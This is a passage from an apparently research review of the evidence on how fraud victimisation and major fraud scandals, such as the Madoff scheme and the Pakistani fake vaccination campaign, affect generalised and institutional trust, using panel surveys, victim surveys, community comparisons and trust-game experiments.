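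The German results seem to contradict the Australian ones. Janssen and colleagues also included financial loss in their model and found no detectable effect on trust. The most likely explanation is that the two surveys asked about different things. About 16% of the Germans reported a financial loss or financial difficulties over 18 months, while only 3% of the Australian answers reported a major worsening over 12 months. Severe financial trouble may affect trust even if ordinary money trouble does not. Losing £200 to a scam is closer to the German category, and losing an entire pension is closer to the Australian one.

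These studies give a rough idea of how much a fraud might lower its victim's trust. The German result for property crime suggests almost no loss, and the Australian one suggests a loss of 0.09 SD, or a little under a quarter of a point on a 0–10 scale. A ruinous fraud would probably lower trust more. When Jetter and Kristoffersen put all the events into one model, a major financial loss lowered trust by 0.179 points on their seven-point scale and a property crime by 0.119. If the two effects add up, a person who suffered both in one year would lose 0.3 points, or 0.22 SD. None of these estimates is for fraud itself, which may lower trust more than burglary does because the fraudster first persuades the victim to rely on him.

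### How long the loss lasts

Few panels date events precisely enough to trace a recovery. The Australian survey comes closest, because respondents said in which quarter of the past year their finances had worsened. Trust was 0.24 points lower among people whose loss had occurred in the last three months, 0.14 lower after four to six months, 0.07 lower after seven to nine, and 0.17 lower after ten to twelve. The gap narrows over the first nine months and then widens, but each figure has a margin of error of about 0.11 to 0.13 points, so the results are compatible with either a slow recovery or trust staying around 0.15 points lower throughout the year. They are not good evidence that trust recovers within a few months of a serious financial loss.

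The German evidence on violence covers a longer period. At the first questionnaire, people who had suffered repeated violence in the previous two years, and none afterwards, were 0.29 SD less trusting than non-victims. Eighteen months later the gap had narrowed by 0.13 SD. Janssen and colleagues write that victims largely recover within 18 months, but less than half of the gap in trust had closed by then. The rest may be lasting damage or a difference that existed before the violence. Two questionnaires are too few to separate these possibilities, and neither recorded exactly when a crime took place.

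Saaranen's Swiss data come from yearly interviews, which make a short-lived dip in trust easier to see, though they concern the pandemic and not crime. He compared how people's answers changed between interviews before, during and after the outbreak. Some people's answers fall in any year by chance and tend to rise again at the next interview, which looks like recovery even if their opinion of others never changed. An exceptionally large share of respondents gave lower answers in spring 2020, so the dip was more than the usual variation, but some of the quick return to earlier levels was probably due to this chance effect. The recovery that Xia and colleagues report is less affected by this problem, because they selected people by whether they had suffered a fraud, not by whether their trust had fallen.

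The Swiss dip and the Chinese recovery both fit the set-point account, but the lasting effects of unemployment in youth do not. One difference is that most people experienced the first shock of the pandemic once, while the young unemployed often lost several jobs or stayed out of work for a long time. If repetition makes a loss of trust last, the concentration of fraud on a few people matters a great deal. Xia Yiwei also found that the risk of another fraud is highest soon after the last one, especially for fraudulent sales, so a repeat victim may be defrauded again before their trust has fully recovered. Xia and colleagues' estimate of up to two years averages over all victims, most of whom had probably suffered only one fraud.

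### Who loses the most trust

In the German panel of 2014 and 2015, victims of violence lost more trust than victims of property crime, and repeat victims of violence lost the most. In Australia, the two kinds of crime had similar effects. Differences between social groups look small where researchers have tested them. Jetter and Kristoffersen found that a major financial loss lowered trust by 0.19 points among women and 0.18 among men, and that the effect did not vary with income.

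Research on other kinds of harm gives conflicting hints about who is most vulnerable. Janssen and colleagues did not test individual differences, but they cite a study of young Americans in which victimisation did the most damage to those least likely to become victims. The suggested reason is that people with many other troubles have less to lose. They also cite an Australian study in which crime lowered well-being most among people whose well-being was already poor.

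The most important gap is the lack of evidence on young victims. Saaranen's results on unemployment and the learning account both suggest that fraud should harm young people's trust most, but the German panel of 2014 and 2015 included nobody under 25, and the findings on repeated fraud come from older people. Studies of younger victims would also need a carefully chosen comparison group of non-victims the same age, because Saaranen found that trust falls substantially at the start of the teenage years and then climbs slowly, never returning to its level at age 14. A 15-year-old who loses money to a fake online shop will probably trust people less the next year, but so will many classmates who never lost anything.

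## Surveys that compare fraud victims with non-victims

Panels rarely include enough fraud victims to study separately, so most evidence on fraud and trust comes from surveys that interview people once. Some researchers ask victims how a fraud affected them. Others ask victims and non-victims the same trust questions and compare the answers.

### What victims report

The Crime Survey for England and Wales asks people, mostly face to face, about crimes they have suffered in the past 12 months, including those they never reported. From interviews in the year to March 2025, the Office for National Statistics estimates that there were 4.2 million incidents of fraud. Victims reported an emotional impact from 71% of these incidents. Annoyance was the most common reaction, at 75%, followed by anger at 49% and shock at 27%, while 23% involved lost confidence or a feeling of vulnerability. These four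 percentages must cover only the incidents with an emotional impact, because the figure for annoyance is higher than 71%. About 16% of all frauds therefore led to loss of confidence or feeling vulnerable.

Loss of confidence is also a poor measure of loss of trust. A victim may lose confidence in her bank, in strangers or in her own judgement. In 13% of incidents, victims reported shame, embarrassment or self-blame. Someone who blames herself may decide to be more careful without thinking worse of other people.

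The British Home Office's *Experiences of victims of fraud and cyber crime* (2025) reports a survey that asked victims directly about trust. In 2019, Ipsos interviewed by telephone 2,450 people who had reported a crime to Action Fraud, then the national reporting centre. Of these, 48% said the crime had affected their trust in other people a great deal or a fair amount, and 44% said the same of their sense of safety online. Fraud victims were more likely than victims of cyber crime, such as hacking and viruses, to report an effect on their trust in people (49% against 37%), and less likely to report one on their sense of safety online (43% against 63%). Victims seem to lose trust mainly in whatever let them down, which for fraud victims is more often a person.

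The 48% figure may be compatible with the panel studies, though their effects seem far smaller. If 48% of victims dropped by one point on a 0–10 trust scale and the rest did not change, the average fall would be 0.48 points, or about 0.19 SD on the European Social Survey's question. That is within the range of the Australian panel's estimates for property crime and major financial loss.

The figure itself is also open to doubt, because the survey included only victims, who cannot know how much they would trust people today if nobody had cheated them. Asking how severe a harm was also encourages people to report some. People who report a fraud may be those it hurt most. On the other hand, a telephone survey misses victims who have stopped answering unknown numbers.

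Ipsos interviewed these victims between 9 and 22 months after they reported the crime. By then, 18% of those who had felt anxious and 22% of those who had felt afraid still did. Changes in habits also seem to fade. The Home Office's *Understanding the cyber crime and fraud victim journey* (2025) draws on long interviews with 56 victims, nearly all of whom had said beforehand that the crime affected them a great deal or a fair amount. Many had stopped shopping or banking online, but most went back to their old behaviour once the shock had passed. Their trust in these channels had apparently recovered at least enough for them to return.

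### Card fraud and fraud by persuasion

Some fraud victims discover an unfamiliar payment on a bank statement, while others spend months talking to someone who turns out to be a criminal. Only the second group has misjudged a person. In the Crime Survey, 79% of frauds involved no contact with the offender. The Office for National Statistics gives separate figures for three categories of fraud.

| Type of fraud | Incidents | No contact with the offender | Full refund, where money was lost |
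|---|---|---|---|
| Bank and credit account fraud | 2.4 million | 90% | 85% |
| Consumer and retail fraud, such as goods that never arrive | 1.1 million | 68% | 48% |
| All other fraud, including investment, romance and lottery scams | 0.6–0.7 million | 58% | 40% |

Across all types of fraud, 70% of victims who lost money got all of it back. Before any refund, 70% of losses were below £250, and only 1% reached £10,000. Any average for "fraud victims" therefore mostly reflects people who lost a modest sum to someone they never dealt with and whose bank repaid them.

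Alashwali, Mysuru Chandrashekar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Impact of Debit/Credit Card Fraud*, surveyed 150 Americans who had found unauthorised charges on their cards. More of them reported a psychological impact than a financial one, and the psychological impact was unrelated to the amount lost. Participants were also asked how far the fraud had damaged their trust in making financial transactions, both at the time and on the day of the survey. More reported damage to that trust than a financial impact. These findings concern channel trust and rely on memories of events up to three years old.

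Whether victims get their money back may matter more than how much the fraudster took. *Scams and Subjective Wellbeing*, by the British consumer organisation Which?, used Crime Survey data from 2017 to 2020 on 17,186 people, including 1,094 fraud victims. On a 0–10 scale, victims' life satisfaction was 0.17 points lower than that of people who had suffered no crime, after adjusting for age, education and other characteristics. Victims who were not reimbursed scored 0.49 points lower than those who were. Victims without a financial loss did not differ detectably from non-victims. American law limits what cardholders can lose if they report a fraud promptly, which may explain why the amount made no difference in Alashwali and colleagues' sample.

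The result is about life satisfaction rather than trust, and Which? acknowledges that people who were already unhappy may be easier to defraud. Still, it is consistent with the Australian finding that a serious financial loss lowers trust even without a crime. It also suggests that refunds could limit the damage from card fraud.

A refund may do less for victims who knew the fraudster. In the Home Office's interviews, people who had dealt with the offender by telephone or face to face felt more personally victimised than most victims of online fraud. The exceptions were victims of online investment and cryptocurrency scams, who felt just as victimised because the scammers had spent weeks or months winning them over. One woman, whom the report calls Monique, paid £100 for two fake festival tickets from a friend of a friend who had seemed normal. She said she was most upset "that someone could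 actually do that to somebody else, another human being".

Bai, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Mental health and psychosocial sequelae of fraud victimization*, reviewed 21 studies of the harm that fraud does to victims. They conclude that psychological harm is more closely related to betrayal and emotional manipulation than to the sum lost, with romance scams as the clearest case. However, the studies of romance scams are small, with 20 participants in one and 19 in another.

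Larger surveys can hide such victims in broad categories. The Home Office's survey puts dating scams in the same group as lottery and inheritance scams, and that group often reported the least emotional harm. The group that includes investment and pension fraud reported the most. Its members lost £45,599 on average, 81% received no refund, and 14% had suicidal thoughts, though the group had only 84 members. Cloned voices and automated scam conversations involve contact with an apparent person, so these smaller groups are probably a better guide to their effects than victims of typical card fraud.

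### Latin America and young people in four countries

The largest comparison of victims with non-victims concerns crime in general. *Do victims of crime trust less but participate more in social organizations?* (Pazzona, 2019) used the AmericasBarometer, a survey of Latin American and Caribbean countries, from 2004 to 2012. About 17% of respondents reported being the victim of a crime in the past year. The analysis of trust in other people included 22,892 victims and 107,104 non-victims.

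Pazzona used propensity score matching. He estimated each person's risk of becoming a victim from characteristics such as age, sex, education, income and country, then compared each victim with the non-victim whose estimated risk was closest. In the sample, 62% reported high trust in other people, and victims were 7 percentage points less likely to do so, a gap of about 0.14 SD. Trust among victims was also 6.5 points lower in the police, 4.4 points lower in the supreme court and about 2 points lower in the media. The larger gaps for the police and courts fit the institutional account, in which people judge the authorities by whether they stop wrongdoing.

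Matching removes only the differences that the survey recorded. Pazzona gives the example of people who work at night, who may be more exposed to crime and may also differ in how much they trust others. He tested how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to explain the result, and he describes the finding on trust as very robust. But by his figures, the gap would no longer be distinguishable from chance if a hidden factor raised the odds of victimisation by 30% and was closely tied to low trust. Living in a dangerous neighbourhood could plausibly be such a factor.

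Matching people on life satisfaction may bias Pazzona's result the other way, because respondents reported their satisfaction after the crime. If crime makes people less satisfied, he was comparing victims with non-victims who were unhappy for other reasons, which could understate the harm.

Victims were also 2.5 percentage points more likely to attend a religious, community, professional or political group every week. Pazzona suggests that they seek support from others. If so, lower trust did not make them withdraw, and they would keep having the honest encounters that, on the learning account, should restore trust. This result is more fragile than the one on trust, because a hidden factor that raised the odds of victimisation by only 10% could explain it. One such factor could be how often people go out, since those who go out more are easier to rob.

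Näsi, Räsänen and colleagues (2017), in *Trust and victimization*, separated online from offline victimisation among people aged 15 to 30 in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Offline victims had less trust in people in general in all four countries, but online victims had less only in Finland and Germany. In the United Kingdom and the United States, online victims reported more trust than other respondents in people they had met only online. Victimisation is unlikely to have made them more trusting. More likely, young people who trust online acquaintances spend more time with them and so meet more dishonest ones.

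Neither study isolates fraud. Pazzona's respondents had mostly suffered theft and other property crime, and Näsi and colleagues' categories cover victimisation in general.

### Imposter scams in the United States

DeLiema, Robb and Wendel (2024), in *What does trust have to do with it?*, studied only imposter scams and found no loss of trust. In these scams, the fraudster pretends to represent a government agency, a company or another organisation. They recruited two online samples of about 1,200 Americans each, balanced by age, sex and ethnicity. About 6% of participants said they had lost money to such a scam.

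Participants rated their trust in the Social Security Administration (the agency that pays US state pensions and that scammers often impersonate), the US government and online transactions. DeLiema and colleagues had predicted that victims would score lower on all three. The table shows the gap between victims and non-victims after adjusting for age, education, income and other characteristics. The gaps are in standard deviations, converted from the paper's rounded estimates.

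| Trust in | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security Administration | −0.08 | +0.10 |
| US government | −0.16 | −0.05 |
| Online transactions | −0.08 | −0.15 |

None of the gaps was statistically significant. Participants then judged whether a series of emails, websites and letters were real or fraudulent. Victims were no more likely than non-victims to label either genuine or fake messages as scams.

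DeLiema and colleagues call this good news for public trust. Their results make a large and lasting fall unlikely, provided that victims started out about as trusting as everyone else, because a drop of half an SD would lie outside the margin of error for every figure in the table. But the samples are too small to rule out smaller effects. Each included only about 70 victims, so each figure has a margin of error of 0.2 to 0.25 SD. Five of the six estimates are negative, and losses like the 0.09 to 0.22 SD found in the Australian panel would be hard to detect here.

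DeLiema and colleagues counted participants as victims if they had ever lost money to an imposter. Xia and colleagues found that trust recovers after about two years, so many of these victims may have lost trust and regained it before the survey. DeLiema and colleagues also did not ask how severe the experience had been.

The most important caveat concerns the comparison group, because about 91% of participants said that imposters had targeted them at some point. If repeated attempts make everyone more suspicious, falling for one may add little further suspicion, and victims will appear no less trusting than non-victims. A survey cannot show whether this has happened when almost everyone in it has been targeted, and the panel studies cannot show it either.

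DeLiema and colleagues reported findings about institutions and channels but did not ask about trust in strangers. A victim could still trust the Social Security Administration while thinking less of people in general.

### Teaching people to recognise scams

The same project tested whether fraud warnings make people too suspicious. DeLiema and colleagues measured undue mistrust, here meaning labelling a genuine message as a scam. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. One control group read about internet addiction, and another read about why it is important to trust the government. A third group read a page of tips on spotting fake emails and websites. The fourth read tips and then practised on eight mock messages, with immediate feedback on each answer.

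When the first sample took the test straight away, participants who had read about internet addiction wrongly labelled 22.6% of the genuine messages as scams. The rate was about 17% among those who had read the tips and about 19% among those who had also practised. The text on trusting the government made no difference.

The second sample took the test a median of 19 days after the training. By then the written tips no longer had an effect, but people who had practised still mislabelled about 5 percentage points fewer genuine messages than the control group. Their advantage in spotting scams over the group that had read about government faded faster, from 13 points to 5. The training worked equally well for previous victims and others. It did not help anyone judge letters, so people may need new training for each new kind of fake.

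These results show that fraud education need not damage channel trust, but not that all warnings are harmless. The tips explained how to check a sender's address or a web link, whereas a bare "beware of scams" notice gives people no way to tell real messages from false ones. DeLiema and colleagues also cite an experiment by Burke and others in which training about investment scams made participants slightly less willing to make legitimate investments.

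### Who falls victim in the first place

Differences in trust that existed before the fraud may distort all these comparisons. DeLiema and colleagues suggest that the victims in their study may have started out more trusting than other people, which would have hidden a loss of trust.

Some evidence suggests that trusting people are easier to defraud. Huang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological Processes of Telecommunications Fraud*, compared 409 defrauded students at a university in Chongqing with 409 people there who reported no fraud. The victims scored higher on gullibility and lower on the disposition to seek the truth. Huang and colleagues measured both traits after the fraud, so the direction of causation is uncertain. Being cheated should make people less gullible if it changes them at all, which suggests that the difference came first. But victims may rate themselves as gullible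 because someone has fooled them. Gullibility, the readiness to believe unreliable claims, is also different from thinking that most people are honest.

The British data support the same conclusion, though less directly. According to the Office for National Statistics, people with degrees are more likely to be fraud victims than people with no qualifications, and households with incomes of £52,000 or more are more likely to be victims than those below £10,400. In DeLiema and colleagues' samples, better educated and richer people also had more confidence in the US government. If they also trust strangers more, a simple comparison of victims with non-victims will understate the harm fraud does to trust.

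Other evidence suggests that victims trust less to begin with. *The Role of Cognition, Personality, and Trust in Fraud Victimization* (Judges, Gallant and colleagues, 2017) cites a study in which victims of lottery fraud trusted significantly less than the general population. It also cites research in which trusting people were better at telling who was trustworthy, perhaps because they have had more practice. If that is right, wary people may be wary because they judge others badly, which may also make them easier to defraud.

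Judges et al. compared 51 fraud victims with 100 non-victims, all aged 60 to 90 and living in Ontario. They used trust questions from the World Values Survey and found no significant difference between the groups. The gap on the general trust question was about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is too small to distinguish from chance with 51 victims, so the result is only weak evidence that fraud leaves trust unchanged. If they coded the answers as the World Values Survey does, 74% of victims and 62% of non-victims gave the trusting answer.

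The direction of the bias probably depends on the crime. A burglar does not need the victim's trust, and in Australia comparing victims of property crime with other people made its effect look more than twice as large as it was. A romance scammer succeeds only with people who come to trust him, so the same comparison could make the harm look too small. Card fraud often happens without the victim's cooperation, and the risk may depend mostly on how often people use their cards. A survey that groups all these victims together mixes biases that run in opposite directions.

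Interviewing the same people before and after a fraud would solve much of this problem. DeLiema and colleagues call for such data, but Bai and colleagues' review found little of it. Of the 21 studies they included after screening more than 5,000 records, seven were purely qualitative, and most of the others surveyed people once. The review's table lists only one longitudinal study, the Chinese panel analysis by Xia and colleagues, which is also the only one whose main outcome was generalised trust. The search may have missed others because it combined terms for fraud with terms for mental health and well-being, which political scientists and economists who study trust seldom use. Bai and colleagues' conclusion that fraud causes "lasting trust erosion" therefore depends heavily on victims' self-reports.

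## Large frauds that became public

When a large fraud becomes public, researchers can study how it affects people who only hear about it, because the news breaks on a known date and concerns some communities more than others. Comparing victims with non-victims cannot measure this effect.

### Comparing communities near to and far from a fraud

Researchers usually use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose investment advisers in towns with many victims managed $100 million each before a fraud came to light and $112 million two years later. Over the same period, advisers in similar towns without victims went from $100 million to $118 million. Assets grew in both places because share prices rose, but they grew by $6 million less near the victims, and researchers would attribute that gap to the fraud. This is reasonable only if assets in both groups would otherwise have grown at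 the same rate, so researchers check whether they did in earlier years.

Victims may withdraw savings simply because they need the money. Researchers who want to isolate distrust therefore exclude the businesses that the fraud hit directly and study how other people treated businesses that had done nothing wrong.

Like the panel studies, this design misses any effect that everyone shares, so it understates the harm if national news makes people in distant towns more suspicious too. Most of these studies also record what people did with their money or their children, so researchers have to infer what people thought.

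### The Madoff scheme

Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of the NASDAQ stock exchange, ran an investment firm that was really a Ponzi scheme, in which the organiser pays earlier investors with money from later ones. It collapsed in December 2008, and later estimates put the losses at $10 billion to $17 billion. *Trust Busting* (Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker, 2018) measures how the fraud affected investors who had no money in it.

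The study took the addresses of Madoff's victims from a list that the bankruptcy court released in February 2009, which contained 10,276 names after duplicates were removed. It then used the yearly filings of 3,951 American investment advisers from 2006 to 2010, excluding 2008, and dropped every adviser known to have invested with Madoff. It measured an adviser's exposure as the number of victims per 1,000 inhabitants in the states where the adviser had clients. An adviser in Ohio with many clients in Florida, where there were many victims, would therefore count as exposed.

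Advisers whose exposure was one standard deviation (SD) higher lost an extra 4.9% of the money they managed, or about $11 million for the median adviser in the sample, who managed $225 million. Exposed advisers also lost 4% to 7% more client accounts than others, so poor investment returns, which shrink accounts without closing them, are unlikely to be the whole explanation. About 2.7% of all advisers went out of business in 2009 or 2010, and an extra SD of exposure raised that probability by 1.2 percentage points.

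Gurun and colleagues estimate that investors withdrew $363 billion because of the scandal. The victims' losses could account for less than 5% of this. The total is less certain than the percentage, because it applies one average effect to every adviser, and a few very large firms managed much of the money. The average adviser in the sample managed eight times as much money as the median adviser. If clients of the largest firms reacted less than others, the total is too high.

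Some of the withdrawn money went into banks. In postal districts with at least one victim, bank deposits grew about 4% more than elsewhere. The extra deposits came to about $97 billion nationwide, or 27% of the estimated withdrawals. Gurun and colleagues could not trace the rest.

The scandal broke during a financial crisis, and Madoff had sought out older and wealthier Jewish investors, who might have moved into cash in any crisis. Gurun and colleagues controlled for local house prices and compared exposed advisers with others in areas of similar wealth, age and religion. They also repeated the calculation for every year from 2002 to 2012. Clients withdrew an abnormal amount of money from exposed advisers only after the fraud came out, and not in the slump that followed the technology bubble. This makes a general habit of caution an unlikely explanation, though the 2008 crisis may have affected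 these communities in a way that an ordinary slump did not.

### How the distrust travelled

Bank deposits grew by more than 5% extra in postal districts where a victim lived and by almost 3% extra where the nearest victim was within ten miles, with no detectable effect beyond that. Gurun and colleagues argue that local newspapers and television would have reached further, so people probably heard about the fraud from friends and neighbours.

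The results on religion suggest the same thing. Exposed advisers lost money only when their clients lived in states with both many victims and a large Jewish population. Madoff had used shared religion to win his victims' confidence, as many organisers of Ponzi schemes do, and the same ties apparently spread distrust afterwards. However, nobody observed the conversations that might have spread this distrust. News media in places with many victims may also have covered the story more heavily, and people who shared Madoff's background may have paid more attention to it wherever they read it.

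Advisers to private funds, the closest match to Madoff's firm, lost about three times as large a share of their assets as managers of personal wealth with the same exposure. By the paper's estimates, one extra standard deviation of exposure reduced an adviser's assets by about 6% if it didn't help clients with financial planning and by about 1.4% if it did.

Gurun and colleagues attribute this to the personal trust that advisers build by talking to clients about pensions and school fees. Someone who has known her adviser for ten years does not need to estimate how honest advisers are in general. Clients choose their advisers, so the result may also reflect the kind of client who wants such help. If the personal trust interpretation is right, particularised trust limits the damage that news about a stranger can do.

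### Confidence in institutions, and how long the effect lasted

Madoff's firm was registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, which had received evidence against him from 2000 onwards. On the institutional account, such a failure should lower confidence in the authorities. In the online appendix to a 2015 draft, Gurun and colleagues tested this with 2,474 answers to Gallup polls, in which people rated their confidence in institutions from 0 (none) to 4 (a great deal). They compared how confidence changed from 2007–2008 to 2009–2010 in postal districts with and without a Madoff victim.

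| Confidence in | All respondents | With college education | Without college education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice system | −0.19 (borderline) | −0.37 | +0.38 (could be chance) |
| Banks | −0.07 (could be chance) | −0.05 (could be chance) | −0.09 (could be chance) |
| Big business | −0.03 (could be chance) | −0.03 (could be chance) | −0.02 (could be chance) |

The fall among college-educated people is equivalent to more than one in three of them moving down a step. People with incomes above $60,000 showed a similar fall. Both groups were more likely to have investments and follow financial news. But the result depends on splitting the sample, and the estimate for people without a college education is just as large in the opposite direction, so it needs confirmation from another survey. The figures for banks and big business have margins of error of about 0.2 points, so they may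 also have fallen modestly.

Gallup's questions were about institutions. Gurun and colleagues also cite a survey study by the economist Luigi Guiso, who found that trust in financial intermediaries fell more in areas where Madoff had more victims. Neither result shows whether people in those areas came to trust strangers less.

The money had not returned to the exposed advisers by 2012, four years after the scandal, whereas victims' trust in people in the Chinese panel tended to recover after about two years. The two findings are compatible, because investors may regain their trust without moving their money back. Gurun and colleagues also acknowledge that investors may simply have learned that theft was more likely than they had thought, and there would be no reason for that lesson to fade.

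### Company frauds, a bank scandal and pyramid schemes

Madoff's fraud was unusual in its size and its link to one community. Giannetti and Wang (2016), in *Corporate Scandals and Household Stock Market Participation*, studied ordinary company frauds across the United States. When a fraud came to light in a state, households there reduced their shareholdings in both fraudulent and honest companies. Even households that had never owned shares in a fraudulent company reduced their shareholdings. On a London School of Economics blog, they add that many households bought more bonds and similar investments instead.

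Frauds tend to come to light at the start of an economic downturn, when people may sell shares for other reasons. To separate the effect of fraud from these other reasons, Giannetti and Wang used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which exposed more frauds in states where it had more clients, regardless of local economic conditions. In the 2014 version of their paper, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to these frauds raised a household's probability of leaving the stock market altogether by 7 percentage points. They attribute the effect to a loss of trust in the stock market.

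People may also turn to a competitor. Staff at the American bank Wells Fargo opened large numbers of accounts that customers had not asked for, and the scandal gave people a reason to doubt banks in general. Yang (2025), in *Trust as an entry barrier*, found that borrowers more exposed to the scandal became more likely to take their mortgages from fintech companies, which lend mainly online. These borrowers still gave their financial details to strangers, but at a different and often newer company.

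Two Colombian pyramid schemes, DMG and DRFE, collapsed in 2008. More than half a million customers had put in funds worth 1.2% of the country's yearly output. Hofstetter, Mejía and colleagues found that savings deposits in banks were 2.9% lower for each standard deviation increase in the schemes' presence in a municipality. Lower deposits are not necessarily a sign of distrust, since customers may have moved their savings from the banks into the schemes. Before the government closed the schemes, customers had also taken out close to 40% more bank loans than similar people, which suggests that many borrowed in order to invest.

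The Colombian collapse may also have reduced trust by increasing crime. According to *Economic shocks and crime*, crime rose more in the districts where the schemes had operated, but only where courts and police were weak and people had little access to small loans. Residents there would have had good reason to trust strangers less, even if they had never heard of the schemes, but no researcher appears to have asked them whether they did.

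### The fake vaccination campaign in Pakistan

In 2011 the CIA recruited a Pakistani doctor to run a hepatitis B vaccination campaign in Abbottabad. Its real purpose was to collect DNA from children in the house where the agency suspected Osama bin Laden was hiding. The health workers who gave the injections did not know this. The *Guardian* revealed the scheme that July, and the Pakistani Taliban used the news to support their claims that vaccinators were spies and that the polio vaccine was a plot to sterilise Muslims.

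*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2021) compared children born before and after the revelation, in districts with more and less support for Islamist parties. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann expected parents in strongly Islamist districts to hear more of the Taliban's messages and find them more believable. They counted a child as vaccinated only if the interviewer had seen the vaccination recorded on the child's card, to avoid relying on parents' memories.

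For each standard deviation of extra support for Islamist parties, the share of children with a first polio vaccination fell by 5.8 percentage points, against an average of 42%, and the share with a first measles vaccination fell by 5.4 points, against an average of 28%. The fall in polio vaccination was about 3 points larger for girls than for boys, which fits the rumour that the vaccine would sterilise girls in particular. Polio cases also rose by about 0.8 per district a year for each standard deviation, roughly doubling the average.

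Parents in these districts also became less likely to take a sick child to a formal doctor and more likely to use spiritualists, homeopaths and chemists. The share of mothers who gave birth with a traditional attendant rose by 3.8 points per SD. The number of vaccination drives did not fall in the strongly Islamist districts compared with others, so the change probably came from parents rather than a shortage of vaccinators.

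The revelation and the propaganda came at almost the same time, and the estimates combine their effects. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann found larger falls in vaccination in districts where fewer people relied on mainstream news, although mainstream outlets had covered the story well. Vaccination also fell more where many people supported the Taliban and got their news from religious leaders. The survey behind these comparisons dates from 2013, so the scandal may have changed where people got their news. Still, the pattern suggests learning of the deception did less harm than hearing a trusted person's interpretation of it.

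The effect weakened among children born after mid-2012. By then vaccinators had begun to involve local religious leaders and to show hesitant parents religious rulings that supported vaccines, which may explain the recovery. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann contrast this recovery with the aftermath of other medical abuses, such as the Tuskegee study in the United States, in which doctors withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis. Research suggests that such abuses reduced the use of health care for generations.

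### Whether distrust stays where it began

| Event | What people used less | What they used more | Kind of trust involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madoff scheme | Unconnected investment advisers | Bank deposits | In a type of transaction; Gallup polls add trust in institutions |
| US company frauds | Shares, including those of honest companies | Bonds and similar investments | In a type of transaction |
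| Wells Fargo scandal | Banks, for mortgages | Online lenders | In an institution |
| Colombian pyramid schemes | Bank deposits | Probably the schemes themselves | None clearly |
| Fake vaccination campaign | Vaccines and formal doctors | Informal healers | In an institution |

Distrust clearly spread from the culprits to others in the same line of business. Advisers who had never met Madoff lost clients, and honest companies lost shareholders. The distrust had the greatest effect on those who most resembled the culprit, and much less on advisers with closer ties to their clients.

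The move to alternatives does not necessarily show that distrust stayed within the affected domain, because the alternatives often required less trust in strangers. The American government insures bank deposits, so a saver can use a bank without believing that bankers are honest. A traditional birth attendant in a Pakistani village is probably a neighbour. Some people may therefore have switched because they trusted strangers less in general. The Wells Fargo result is the clearest evidence against this explanation, because borrowers moved to companies they knew less well.

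None of these researchers asked the general trust question, so their studies cannot settle whether large frauds erode generalised trust. The fall in confidence in American criminal justice is the best sign that distrust spread from one domain to another, and criminal justice had arguably failed. If the institutional account is right, trust in strangers should eventually fall too. Researchers could test this by asking the general trust question in the same postal districts before and after a scandal.

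### One famous fraud and many anonymous ones

Madoff's case shows that a single dishonest person can lower trust in thousands of others. He was one adviser out of several thousand, so his guilt alone gave investors little reason to distrust the rest. But the case also revealed that a regulator could ignore warnings for years, which was relevant to every adviser. People learn less about enforcement from an automated scam call, because most already assume that the caller will get away with it.

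People can also treat a famous culprit as an exception because they know who he is. Anonymous fraudsters might be anyone, which could make it easier to blame people in general. But a victim may picture them as a gang in another country and trust her own neighbours as much as before. Madoff cheated people who thought of him as one of their own, so his case is weak evidence of how they would have reacted to a thief they had never met.

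If distrust spreads mainly among people who know victims personally, small frauds may matter more than their lack of publicity suggests. Fraud is so common in England and Wales that many people there must know a recent victim. However, a refunded card payment is unlikely to alarm neighbours as much as the loss of a family's savings.

Studies of single scandals also cannot show the effect of repeated ones. The closest evidence is Giannetti and Wang's finding that, within the same state, households that had lived through more company frauds held fewer shares. This suggests that the effects accumulate, at least in the affected domain. Such households also tend to be older, so the finding depends on how well the comparison controls for age. In Pakistan, health workers had time to win parents back after one scandal, and a new deception every month would have made that much harder.

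Comparing trust among people near a fraud with trust among people far from it requires a fraud with a date and a place. AI-enabled deception mostly has neither, because automated calls and fabricated videos can reach every town at once and increase gradually. The comparison would work only if a wave of scams struck some cities or language groups well before others, and if researchers had already surveyed people in both groups about their trust in strangers.

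## Experiments on meeting or hearing about dishonest people

Researchers cannot choose the victims of real frauds, but in an experiment they can randomly assign people to meet or hear about a dishonest person and then ask everyone about trust. Any earlier difference between the groups is therefore due to chance. However, researchers have to keep the harm small, usually a few euros or an unpleasant story, and they nearly always measure trust in the same sitting.

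### Unfair treatment by one stranger and trust in the next

Schwerter and Zimmermann (2019), in *Determinants of trust*, tested whether one person's unfairness changes how much people trust someone else. At a laboratory in Bonn, each participant and a partner typed ten long strings of letters and numbers each. Together they earned €10, which the partner either split equally or kept. The participant then had €5 for a trust game with a new person, in which the experimenters doubled the amount sent.

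Participants whose partner had shared the money sent €2.49 on average, while those whose partner had kept it all sent €1.13, a gap of about 0.9 SD. Going unpaid might lower trust by itself, perhaps by putting people in a bad mood, so another group did the typing alone and a computer decided at random whether to pay them. In that group, the paid participants sent only €0.29 more than the unpaid ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

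In a follow-up experiment, participants stated only how much they expected strangers to return. When a computer decided whether the partner got the whole €10, participants who received nothing were about as optimistic as those who received half. They were more pessimistic only when the partner had made the choice.

Schwerter and Zimmermann ruled out the explanation that people had learned something about how honest others are. Before the trust game, they told every participant that exactly half of the partners had shared, so a participant's own encounter gave no further evidence about people in general. At the end, 84 of 95 participants could still state the figure. Yet those with selfish partners expected strangers to return €0.60 for each euro sent, while those with fair partners expected €0.91.

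Schwerter and Zimmermann suggest that a recent personal experience comes to mind easily and crowds out statistics about how honest people are. If so, telling a recent fraud victim that most people are honest may do little to reassure her.

The experiment is weaker evidence that bad treatment lowers trust than the gap between people with fair and selfish partners suggests, because it had no neutral group. Among people who received nothing, those with a selfish partner sent €1.13, almost the same as the €1.28 sent by those whom the computer had left unpaid. Among people who received €5, those with a fair partner sent €2.49 and those paid by the computer sent about €1.57. Most of the gap may therefore come from fair partners raising trust. Schwerter and Zimmermann caution against comparing the partner and computer settings directly, since only one group learned how other people had behaved,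 but their data cannot show that an unfair partner does more damage than bad luck.

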